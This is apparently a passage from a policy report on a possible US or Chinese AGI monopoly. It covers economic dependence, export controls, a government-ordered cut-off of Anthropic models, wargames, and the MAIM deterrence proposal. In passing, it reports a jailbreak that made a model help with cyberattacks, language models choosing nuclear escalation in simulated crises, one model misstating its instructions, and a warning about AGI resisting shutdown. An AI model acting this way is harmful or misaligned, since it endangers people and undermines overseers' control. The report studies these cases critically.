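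China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web. Software surveys don't measure this kind of adoption. AGI would need machines to act on the physical world, so even if China got AGI a year after the United States, it might put it to work in factories sooner.

### Closing, stable or widening

The gap in months between public American and Chinese models looks roughly stable. Most of the lags measured in 2026 fall within the range of the previous three years. The exception is Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days, which is measured against a single American model. Headlines about a vanished American lead followed a few good Chinese releases, but new American models then restored much of that lead.

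The gap in capability has probably grown. Epoch AI compares the four-month lag of open-weight models to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. If progress has become that much faster, a lag of the same number of months now represents a larger capability difference, as in Davidson's example of accelerating economies.

The first Chinese models trained entirely after the November 2026 restrictions will help show how much Chinese labs depend on American chips and model outputs. If these models fall to a year behind on private tests such as PortBench, American chips and outputs mattered as much as the House committees believe. If they stay six or seven months behind, Chinese research is more independent than the committees believe. A Chinese model that took first place on private tests, or reached the frontier using only Chinese chips, would be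 strong evidence that the gap was closing.

If Chinese models kept falling further behind, measured in months, while AI agents took over longer and harder research tasks, that would suggest AI was speeding up American AI research in a way rivals could not match. Faster American progress alone would be weaker evidence, because a follower that keeps copying speeds up too. The change most likely to go unnoticed is a longer delay between finishing a model and releasing it. American companies could then be pulling away while Chinese models seemed to be catching up on every public test.

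## Dependence on a leading AI power: theory and recent cases

Most countries have no company competing to build the most advanced AI, whether the American lead is three months or nine. Businesses and governments outside the United States and China mostly rent American models or run Chinese open-weight ones. Under an AGI monopoly, they would all depend on a single supplier.

### How trade becomes influence

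The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how ordinary trade can give one government power over another. Any government can threaten to stop its citizens from trading with a foreign country, and the threat is most effective against a country that would struggle to find other buyers or sellers. Hirschman called the resulting power the influence effect. The book went almost unnoticed at first, as Eichengreen recalls in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, but economists have returned to it now that governments openly use trade as a weapon.

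Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany, which bought crops from southeastern Europe at generous prices in the 1930s. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Bulgaria benefited greatly from this trade, so losing it would have hurt badly. A country with AGI could gain similar influence by selling AGI services cheaply.

Hirschman's later essay *Beyond asymmetry* links the book to dependency theory, which focuses more on how trade affects the weaker economy over decades. In 1950 the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch divided the world into a centre that made industrial goods and a periphery that sold it food and raw materials. He argued that the centre kept the gains from its rising productivity as higher wages and profits, while the periphery's gains went to its customers as lower prices. The periphery therefore had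 to export more and more to buy the same machines. Andre Gunder Frank went further and blamed trade with the centre for keeping poor countries poor.

South Korea and Taiwan, which grew rich by exporting to the centre, are strong evidence against Frank. Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto had a more careful version of dependency theory. They argued that a dependent country can industrialise, but that foreign firms choose its technology and the local elites who profit from this have little reason to change it. Their version applies well to AI, because a country could grow quickly using rented AI while having no say in how the AI develops.

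In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished a country's sensitivity to the disruption of a relationship, the harm done before it adjusts, from its vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has adopted the best available alternative. If two countries each import 35% of their oil, a sudden shortage hurts both, but if only one can switch to domestic fuel at moderate cost, the other is much more vulnerable. In asymmetric interdependence, both sides need the relationship, but one would lose much less by ending it, which gives that side an advantage in bargaining. Keohane and Nye added that it may still fail to get its way, because the weaker side may care more about the issue and be more willing to suffer.

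Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) shifted attention from pairs of countries to networks. Networks such as banking and the internet tend to form around a few hubs, because everyone wants to connect where others already have. A state with legal power over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. A company that runs an AI model in its own data centres can also read its customers' requests and refuse to serve them. A state with a monopoly on AGI and authority over such a company might be able to do both worldwide.

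### What a threat to stop trading is worth

Suppose a country that supplies AI services would lose 1 a year if trade with a customer country stopped, and the customer would lose 10, even after both had made the best alternative arrangements. The supplier threatens to stop unless the customer makes a concession, such as cheap land for a military base. The customer is better off conceding anything worth less than 10 than losing the trade, but the supplier would also lose if the customer refused. If they bargain equally well, the customer concedes 4.5, which is half the difference between their losses, and each is then 5.5 better off than without the trade.

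The customer might reduce its possible loss from 10 to 3 by maintaining its own second-rate AI industry at a cost of 2 a year. The threat would then be worth only 1, and the customer would pay 3 in total instead of 4.5. The industry would therefore be worth maintaining even if the customer kept buying the supplier's better AI. If the industry cost 4 a year, the total would be 5, and the customer would do better to stay dependent.

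The supplier would earn more by asking for 2.5 than by driving the customer to build an industry. But once the customer had given up that option, the supplier could ask for 4.5 again. This is the commitment problem from bargaining models of war, except that here it leads to wasted money instead of fighting.

Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, tested similar reasoning on trade from 2001 to 2021. They measured one country's power over another by how much more the second depended on the first than vice versa, giving extra weight to goods that are hard to replace. They compared this with 19 million recorded dealings between governments, from friendly meetings to military threats. When one country's power over another rose by one standard deviation, dealings between the two increased by an average of 38% the following year. The result shows that dependence leads governments to deal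 with each other more, but Liu and Yang could not tell what either side gained from those dealings.

They also found that countries insure themselves as the example predicts, buying less from a partner country when a close election moves it away from them politically. The Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that, by their measure, China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. The measure is built around goods such as chemicals and machinery, so it probably misses much of the influence that comes from American software and AI.

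### Chips and rare earths

The United States controls the designs of the best AI chips, and China controls most of the supply of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, electric motors and missiles. Both countries have used export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad. The American chip controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

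| Date | Action | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | China halted rare-earth exports to Japan after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain | Japan released the captain and later financed an Australian producer | Exports resumed within months; China's share of Japan's supply fell from almost 90% to about 60% over a decade |
| October 2022 | The United States barred sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China | Nvidia designed weaker chips that met the rules; Chinese firms stockpiled, smuggled and rented better ones | Washington tightened the rules repeatedly; Chinese models stayed months behind |
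| January 2025 | The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip sales worldwide | Industry and allies protested | The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | The United States stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, one of the weaker chips | Nvidia lobbied for a reversal | Washington relented in July, but Chinese officials then discouraged firms from buying the chip |
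| April 2025 | China required licences for seven rare earths after new American tariffs | Some carmakers ran short of magnets and paused production; Washington negotiated | Exports partly recovered under a truce, and Washington lifted curbs on chip-design software |
| October 2025 | China extended its controls to more metals and to foreign goods containing traces of them | President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff | Both governments suspended their newest measures for a year |
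| November 2026 | The United States required licences for chips in foreign data centres that sell a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence | Too early to judge |

China's mineral controls brought concessions within weeks, which the American chip controls never did. Car factories stop without magnets, but AI companies that lose access to the best chips can keep working with older or rented ones. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the United States was highly sensitive to the loss of rare earths. Its vulnerability should fall as other countries open mines and refineries, although Japan still bought most of its supply from China a decade after 2010. China's dependence on American chips involves less sensitivity and more vulnerability. The shortage did little immediate damage, but it has limited Chinese AI companies for years.

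The holder of an AGI monopoly would want robots, drones and power equipment, many of which need rare-earth magnets. If the United States got AGI next year, China could still delay production of much of what the AGI designed by restricting magnet exports.

The November 2026 rule shows how a contest between two powers affects countries outside it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy. The limit for a data centre is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned companies. Local companies there now need the US government's permission to expand,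 even if they have no Chinese customers.

### Cutting off access to models

Withdrawing access to software takes even less time than stopping a shipment. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. That September Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese groups, wherever they are based.

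In 2026, governments began to take part in deciding who could use AI models. Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that Anthropic first released its Mythos model, which is very good at finding software flaws, to a short list of organisations that included no foreign firms or governments. When Anthropic wanted to add others, the US government objected. The European Union got access about two months after the first American organisations, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

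The most important case began on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off all foreign nationals from its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

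The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get Fable to ignore its safeguards and help with cyberattacks. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had alerted officials after his researchers found one. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

European politicians reacted with alarm. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several who called for Europe to build its own models, and former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

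The export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported their end on 30 June. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that Fable came back the next day with extra safeguards, while Mythos initially returned only to approved American government bodies and members of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme.

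As AI Frontiers argues, the cut-off probably did Europe little economic harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable and remained available, and few European businesses needed the very best model. Washington also demanded nothing from Europe. AI Frontiers suggests it may have wanted to withdraw Fable from Americans too, and used export law because it was available. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the United States would use AI to coerce its allies, but good evidence that it could, because GPT-5.5 was also American and a second letter could have removed it. Only open-weight models were out of Washington's reach. Under an AGI monopoly, there would be no comparable model to switch to.

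### American companies that depend on Chinese models

Some American companies also depend on Chinese AI. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), these models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. The company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, as Semafor reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

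The committees compare this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. The comparison exaggerates Beijing's present leverage. China could not switch off Airbnb's assistant, because Airbnb has its own copy of the model. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer. Six months is also short compared with the years it took to remove Huawei's equipment.

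Beijing's leverage comes from controlling access to future models. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the committees cite reports that Beijing has considered keeping its most advanced models at home. A company that had built its products around Qwen might then have to pay more, switch or fall behind. Researchers at a Chinese state academy have described the strategy as cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which is close to what Hirschman thought Germany was doing in Bulgaria. The committees also worry that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, a danger that exists even if China never withdraws access.

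The two Republican chairmen want an American open-weight alternative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). So the country with the strongest AI is taking out the same kind of insurance as the customer in the earlier example.

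### Leicht's permanent periphery

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues that countries without frontier AI could permanently lose their bargaining power. He assumes that AI keeps improving, that American developers take most of the gains, and that AI comes to dominate both the economy and statecraft.

In Leicht's account, American developers will then ration access. They fear distillation and misuse, they are short of computing power, and favouring American customers helps with all three problems. Even a two-month delay would matter, because companies that always get better AI first can keep reinvesting what they gain. In cyberattacks and financial trading, no AI is good enough if an opponent has a better one. Other countries would still suffer from AI-enabled crime and cheaper foreign competitors. They would also lose bargaining power as they had less and less that the leading country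 wanted.

Leicht thinks countries are most likely to end up there by trying to become independent. A government that makes its companies use inferior domestic AI raises their costs, so it has to shield them from foreign competition. The longer this continues, the more painful it becomes to reopen the economy. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries for a time and then competed successfully, but they were growing faster than the outside world. He doubts that ageing European countries could do the same against an economy with frontier AI.

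The argument is strongest on the drawbacks of protection. The word "permanent" is harder to justify, because the gap would have to keep growing. If AI research slowed, or methods kept leaking as they do now, a country months behind would stay months behind and could still bargain. Leicht also expects Chinese companies to stop releasing open-weight models, but they had not done so by late 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that September that the newest model from China's Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as an early version of Mythos. Countries that Washington had kept off the Mythos list could therefore download something similar five months later. Criminals could download it too, so open-weight models do not straightforwardly make other countries safer.

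### What other countries can still withhold

The American AI industry relies on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chips and fast memory from South Korea. Liu and Yang single out Taiwan as having much more power than its size suggests, because its chips are so hard to replace. Leicht also lists factory skills in Germany, Italy and Japan, and medicine production in India. AI Frontiers adds British expertise in testing AI, and the revenue and usage data that American companies get from foreign customers.

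Electricity and building sites may be the easiest of these to trade. Developers are clearly short of computing capacity. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for it. Leicht suggests that countries offer land, power and political support for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models that run there. If Washington broke the deal, American companies would risk losing computers they had already paid for. The host would take a risk too, because chips lose their value quickly without new models. But the supplier would lose more by ending the relationship, and in the earlier example a larger loss weakens its threats.

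These advantages have two weaknesses. The countries that hold them would have to act together, and each has a reason to make its own deal. The Netherlands would face American retaliation if it withheld machines, while South Korea might be rewarded for not joining in. The advantages would also lose value as AGI helped the United States make its own chipmaking machines and memory. Sytsma's simulations likewise favoured acting early against an intelligence explosion. A country with something to withhold should therefore trade it for access now.

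### National programmes and pooled projects

The largest programme outside the two leading countries is European. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic, the European Commission published a package with a target of €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment in chips, data centres, AI and open-source software over ten years. The Commission hopes to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. As Nolan reports, it has not confirmed where the money will come from, and only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

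Even at its full size, the programme would come to about $49 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the biggest American technology firms are spending on computing clusters in 2026. The EU now gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside, so the programme could reduce its dependence but not end it.

Smaller national programmes mostly buy American hardware. In 2024 India set aside about $1.25 billion over five years for its programme, and in October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies. Such programmes give a country computers on its own soil, trained engineers and models in its own languages, but little protection against a government that can refuse to license the next generation of chips.

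Several middle powers could instead build a frontier model together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with countries such as Canada, Britain, Australia and Singapore. By June 2026 Leicht had estimated that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years and need around 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips, more than ten times South Korea's order. He expected each six months of delay to add $100 billion.

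That is $125 billion a year, the same as Meta's planned investment for 2026, according to AI Frontiers. A group of rich democracies could afford it. But Meta's models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the money would not guarantee success. The project would need American chips, and at first American coding agents, both of which Washington could refuse to supply. Leicht thinks that the project would be the only complete protection against losing access, but that it probably won't happen, because no finance ministry wants to borrow so much for a product with no obvious customers.

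Cheaper options make more sense for now. Oxford professor Sandra Wachter suggests that Europe focus on smaller, more efficient models. Governments could also keep tested open-weight models ready on domestic computers, so that hospitals and power companies could switch to them within days. These backups would not have matched Fable in June 2026, but they would have kept essential services running. They would not be enough against a state with AGI, and by the time that was clear, it would probably be too late to start a pooled project.

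### When dependence holds and when customers leave

In the earlier example, a customer stays with its supplier as long as it expects meeting the supplier's demands to be better than the alternative. Dependence is therefore most stable when the supplier needs something in return and its demands are modest and predictable. Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and other technology, fits this description. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel belong to it, and India joined in February 2026. Some of these countries have their own reasons to fear China, which makes an American supplier more attractive.

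Sudden or arbitrary restrictions lead customers to seek other suppliers, though they usually remain partly dependent on the original one. Japan found new sources of rare earths after 2010 but still buys most of its supply from China. The European Parliament replaced Google with a French search engine, and Germany, France and the Netherlands have moved some public services off Microsoft. Those changes followed American tariffs and the demand that Denmark hand over Greenland, and came before the June order. Customers evidently judge a supplier by all of its behaviour, so careful handling of AI exports would not reassure allies whom Washington was threatening over other matters.

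In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticised his own earlier theory for overlooking how weaker countries respond to dependence. Germany was Bulgaria's most important trading partner, but Bulgaria mattered little to Germany. The weaker country therefore tends to work harder to escape such a relationship than the stronger one does to maintain it. This is a good reason to doubt that dependence on today's AI will last. The argument is weaker for AGI, because a government with unlimited artificial officials could pay close attention to every small country at once.

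Countries can also escape dependence much more easily when a second supplier exists. Chinese open-weight models already limit what the United States can demand, because a customer that has downloaded one keeps it whatever either government does. If the United States gained a monopoly on AGI, that limit would largely disappear. Countries that saw this coming would have to decide beforehand whether to help China catch up, for example by selling it chipmaking equipment or hosting its data centres. Brazil, Malaysia and Indonesia have less to fear from China than Japan does, and since November 2026 they have needed American licences for their chips. They would have good reason to buy from Huawei if it had chips to spare, but it cannot meet demand even within China, so for now they have few other suppliers.

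## How exercise players and governments have responded to a possible AGI lead

Burdette and Demelash concluded that the risk of a preventive attack over AGI depends heavily on what leaders think the first country to build it would gain. No leader has yet had to decide whether to launch such an attack, so researchers have put experienced people, and more recently language models, into simulated crises to see what they choose. What the American and Chinese governments have said and done provides a rough check on the results.

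### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises imitate a meeting of the senior officials who advise an American president in a crisis. According to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), RAND picks 10 to 16 players for their careers and knowledge, and they spend two hours on a crisis that unfolds over two turns. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players recommend a response to the president. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios at about the time the first results came out in October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later total of "hundreds".

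*Infinite Potential*, a companion report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes the scenario closest to an AGI monopoly, Two Moonshots. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on getting AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

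In six runs of the exercise, players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company was right. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players' views on first-mover advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

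This fits Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, since players in each run faced the same scenario and still disagreed about what to do. But the players already had their own beliefs, and someone who distrusts China may more readily believe in a first-mover advantage. "Aggressive" also covers measures such as speeding up American AI or holding back China's, so these players did not necessarily support bombing a data centre. The six runs had at most 96 players in total, and the format has no Chinese team to respond to their recommendations.

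In another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, the United States suffers a massive cyberattack and cannot tell who is responsible. Over four runs, Smith and colleagues found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Players learn in the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents are to blame. A government that already feared a rival's AGI might not wait for that information, and could treat an accident as the start of a war.

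### Intelligence Rising

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two others play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policies, which can be anything from a treaty to a cyberattack, and decides where to direct its AI research. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

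In "quite a few" of these games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from getting the most advanced AI in the game, which is roughly AGI. Some attackers used cyber operations to halt or steal the project. Other games ended in conventional war, and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. The facilitators think the attackers felt justified because, with no agreement protecting their independence, they saw the leader's AI as a threat to their existence. These players faced the commitment problem from the bargaining model.

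Many games ended without a monopoly because several teams reached the most advanced AI in the final turn. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, and it helped teams that were behind. A late theft could reverse the lead when one side was ahead in AI research and the other in cyber power.

Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity secretly broke the agreement. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The games that went well usually involved governments that had recognised the danger early and spent years building trust.

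These results do not support probability estimates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many games "quite a few" is, and the facilitators filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. The three facilitators had also designed the game, ruled on the players' actions and helped write the paper. At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is unusually high. None of the in-person games took place in China, so the portrayal of the Chinese government mostly reflected outsiders' ideas of it. Players portrayed it as at least as careful about AI safety as the American government.

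The rules may explain some of the late attacks. Teams have victory conditions, and the game stops once someone deploys the most advanced AI, so a team about to lose has little reason not to attack. A real government would have to live through the war it started. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, to surprise the players. They later found that real progress had been closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts.

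### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used language models as the players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games.

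Two of the seven scenarios describe a power transition, with one state rising and the other declining. Payne reports strong support for power transition theory. Rising states escalated faster, declining states wrote about protecting their global credibility, and reasoning about a closing window of opportunity appeared in all of these games.

The prompts make this result much less impressive. Payne told the model playing the rising state, "This is your moment to challenge the established order", and warned the one playing the declining state that looking weak would speed up its decline. Claude, playing a rising state, justified bold action on the grounds that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The scenario prompts in Payne's appendix do not contain that statement. Claude was either repeating some other instruction from Payne or inventing the statement after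 being told that its moment had come. Payne would need to run the same crisis with and without the lines about opportunity and decline to find out whether the models would reason this way unprompted.

The rules also reward escalation. The side that chooses the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, although threats against cities count for less until someone has used a nuclear weapon. The published rules don't make the rising state stronger over time, so a declining state that waits loses only what its opponent takes by escalating. In the bargaining model, it loses power even if neither side acts. The games therefore test how models respond to being told they are in decline, not how they respond to actual decline.

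GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of its games with one. The median of its highest escalation in each game rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening the enemy's cities. A report that a rival will have AGI within 12 months sets a kind of deadline, but these results may not be a warning about AGI, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories, including one in which failing to strike first "means certain destruction". Payne acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate the two effects.

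Language models are doubtful substitutes for leaders. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the crisis was described. In Payne's games, no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, whereas Khrushchev made a very large concession in 1962 by withdrawing Soviet missiles from Cuba. Payne's study is better evidence of the danger of asking these models for advice in a crisis than of what a government would do.

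### What American officials say

American officials often talk like the more aggressive players in Two Moonshots. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and President Trump has a slogan about winning AI. When the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in November 2026, its announcement referred to "American Super Intelligence Technology".

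The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces part of this outlook to the early 2020s, when people who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI began to focus on China and the "unspecified advantages" it would gain by reaching AGI first. "Unspecified" is a fair criticism, because a government that wants to win but hasn't worked out what it would gain could easily overestimate the benefits.

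RAND told a congressional hearing in March 2025 that the United States should prepare for AGI. The Washington Times (2025) reported that RAND's witness also warned of a misaligned AGI that might resist being turned off, which would endanger even the country that built it. Later that year David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, publicly rejected the idea that one model would improve itself so quickly that it left the others behind, pointing out that the leading models were performing at similar levels. An official who thinks this way can still want to win, but winning would mean selling more AI than China, and no country would have a monopoly for others to fight over.

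Public statements are also weak evidence of private belief. Talk of a race can help an agency get a bigger budget, help a company avoid regulation, or persuade a rival that competing is hopeless. An official may say that the winner takes everything without believing it, and a listener in Beijing can't be sure whether the official means it.

### How China approaches AGI

Many Americans who want to race to build AGI assume that China is already doing so. In an August 2026 report, CNAS considered four interpretations of whether, and how far, China is pursuing AGI, and concluded that a messy, still-changing mixture of all four describes it best. AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing's AI policy, but it is not the main goal of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it may never be.

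This makes the premise of Two Moonshots less realistic, at least for now, because the scenario begins with a clear decision by the Communist Party. American intelligence is more likely to face mixed signs that both hawks and doves can use to support what they already think.

Some Chinese writing stresses shared danger. A paper hosted by Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that no major power wants to fall behind, but argues that no country can manage the most serious risks alone. It calls for AI safety to be on the agenda when American and Chinese leaders meet. This could be sincere or a way to slow down a stronger competitor, since a country that was behind would have reason to say it in either case.

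### Whether either government acts as if a monopoly were close

Most visible spending on AI is private, and companies still run the leading American projects two years after the commission's call for a Manhattan Project. The $200 billion programme that alarmed players in Two Moonshots is less than a third of what the biggest American technology firms are spending on computing clusters in 2026. If a huge investment were enough to convince a government that its rival was about to get a decisive AGI, this spending should already have caused a crisis in Beijing.

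Export controls are the best evidence that Washington takes the danger of a Chinese lead seriously. But in 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, which would have been strange if it expected the race to be over within a year or two. If Beijing expected the same, it would have been just as strange for Chinese officials to discourage companies from buying those chips, and for Beijing to let its companies publish the weights of very capable models. These choices make more sense if both governments expect a long competition and want to depend less on each other.

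Military preparations suggest the same thing. According to China-US Focus, the American and Chinese armed forces both hope AI will make their soldiers and weapons faster and more effective, but these uses are still fairly limited. Both are also exploring AI for command and battlefield management. In May 2026 the US Army rehearsed a cyber war in which an enemy's AI adapted its attacks, arguably faster than human defenders could respond. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the exercise was set in the Indo-Pacific in 2027 and included US Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies. The Army was therefore preparing for an opponent with very good AI, which is nearly the opposite of expecting an American monopoly.

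Fear of AGI is unlikely to have started China's rapid nuclear build-up, because researchers found the country's new fields of missile silos in satellite images in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The build-up would still be a sensible precaution against an American AGI that could threaten China's second strike.

Spying is weak evidence of what either government expects. Governments steal valuable technology whether or not they think it will determine who dominates the world. A Chinese theft of an American model could be either ordinary industrial espionage or an attempt to prevent a monopoly.

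Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and CNAS reports that they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A government would have little reason to accept limits if it expected to have a monopoly within months, but would want them urgently if it expected its rival to have one. Agreeing to more talks commits neither side to much, and six months later Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to chips. Washington seems to want both a lead and a way to manage the risks, which most of the exercise players treated as competing goals.

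On the public evidence, both governments act as though AI will matter a great deal over many years, and neither acts as though the other is about to gain permanent control. This is more reassuring than the exercises, but governments have so far faced an easier decision than the players. In a two-hour exercise, the facilitator tells the players that the news is important and asks them to decide what to do. By contrast, when OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that he personally agreed AGI had arrived, officials could dismiss it as one executive's opinion.

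They might find it harder to dismiss a secret intelligence report or an AI-driven cyberattack that nobody could explain. CNAS expects governments' choices to change as one country nears AGI, then has it alone, and then the other gets it too, but warns that officials may not be able to tell which phase they are in. It recommends better ways of tracking what goes into AGI and what the leading systems can do, much as the players in Two Moonshots wanted. Most of the conduct described here came before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the other AI breakthroughs of autumn 2026, so an official who doubted in the summer that AGI was close may have stopped doubting since.

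## Whether threats, restraint or agreed limits could prevent a war over AGI

An official who believed that a rival was about to gain a lasting monopoly on AGI would face the commitment problem, because the future monopolist could not credibly promise to leave other states alone. A proposal to keep the peace must therefore stop the shift in power, make the promise believable, or make an attack look pointless even to a government that distrusts the promise. Researchers have suggested ways to do each, and AI companies added their own plans in autumn 2026.

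### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal relies on threats. In their 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that no great power would wait while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, which might begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. The paper called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

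Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts a rival's project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM is a neat answer to the commitment problem because China would not have to trust an American promise if it could stop the United States from becoming strong enough to break it. If the threat worked in both directions, neither country would get a monopoly.

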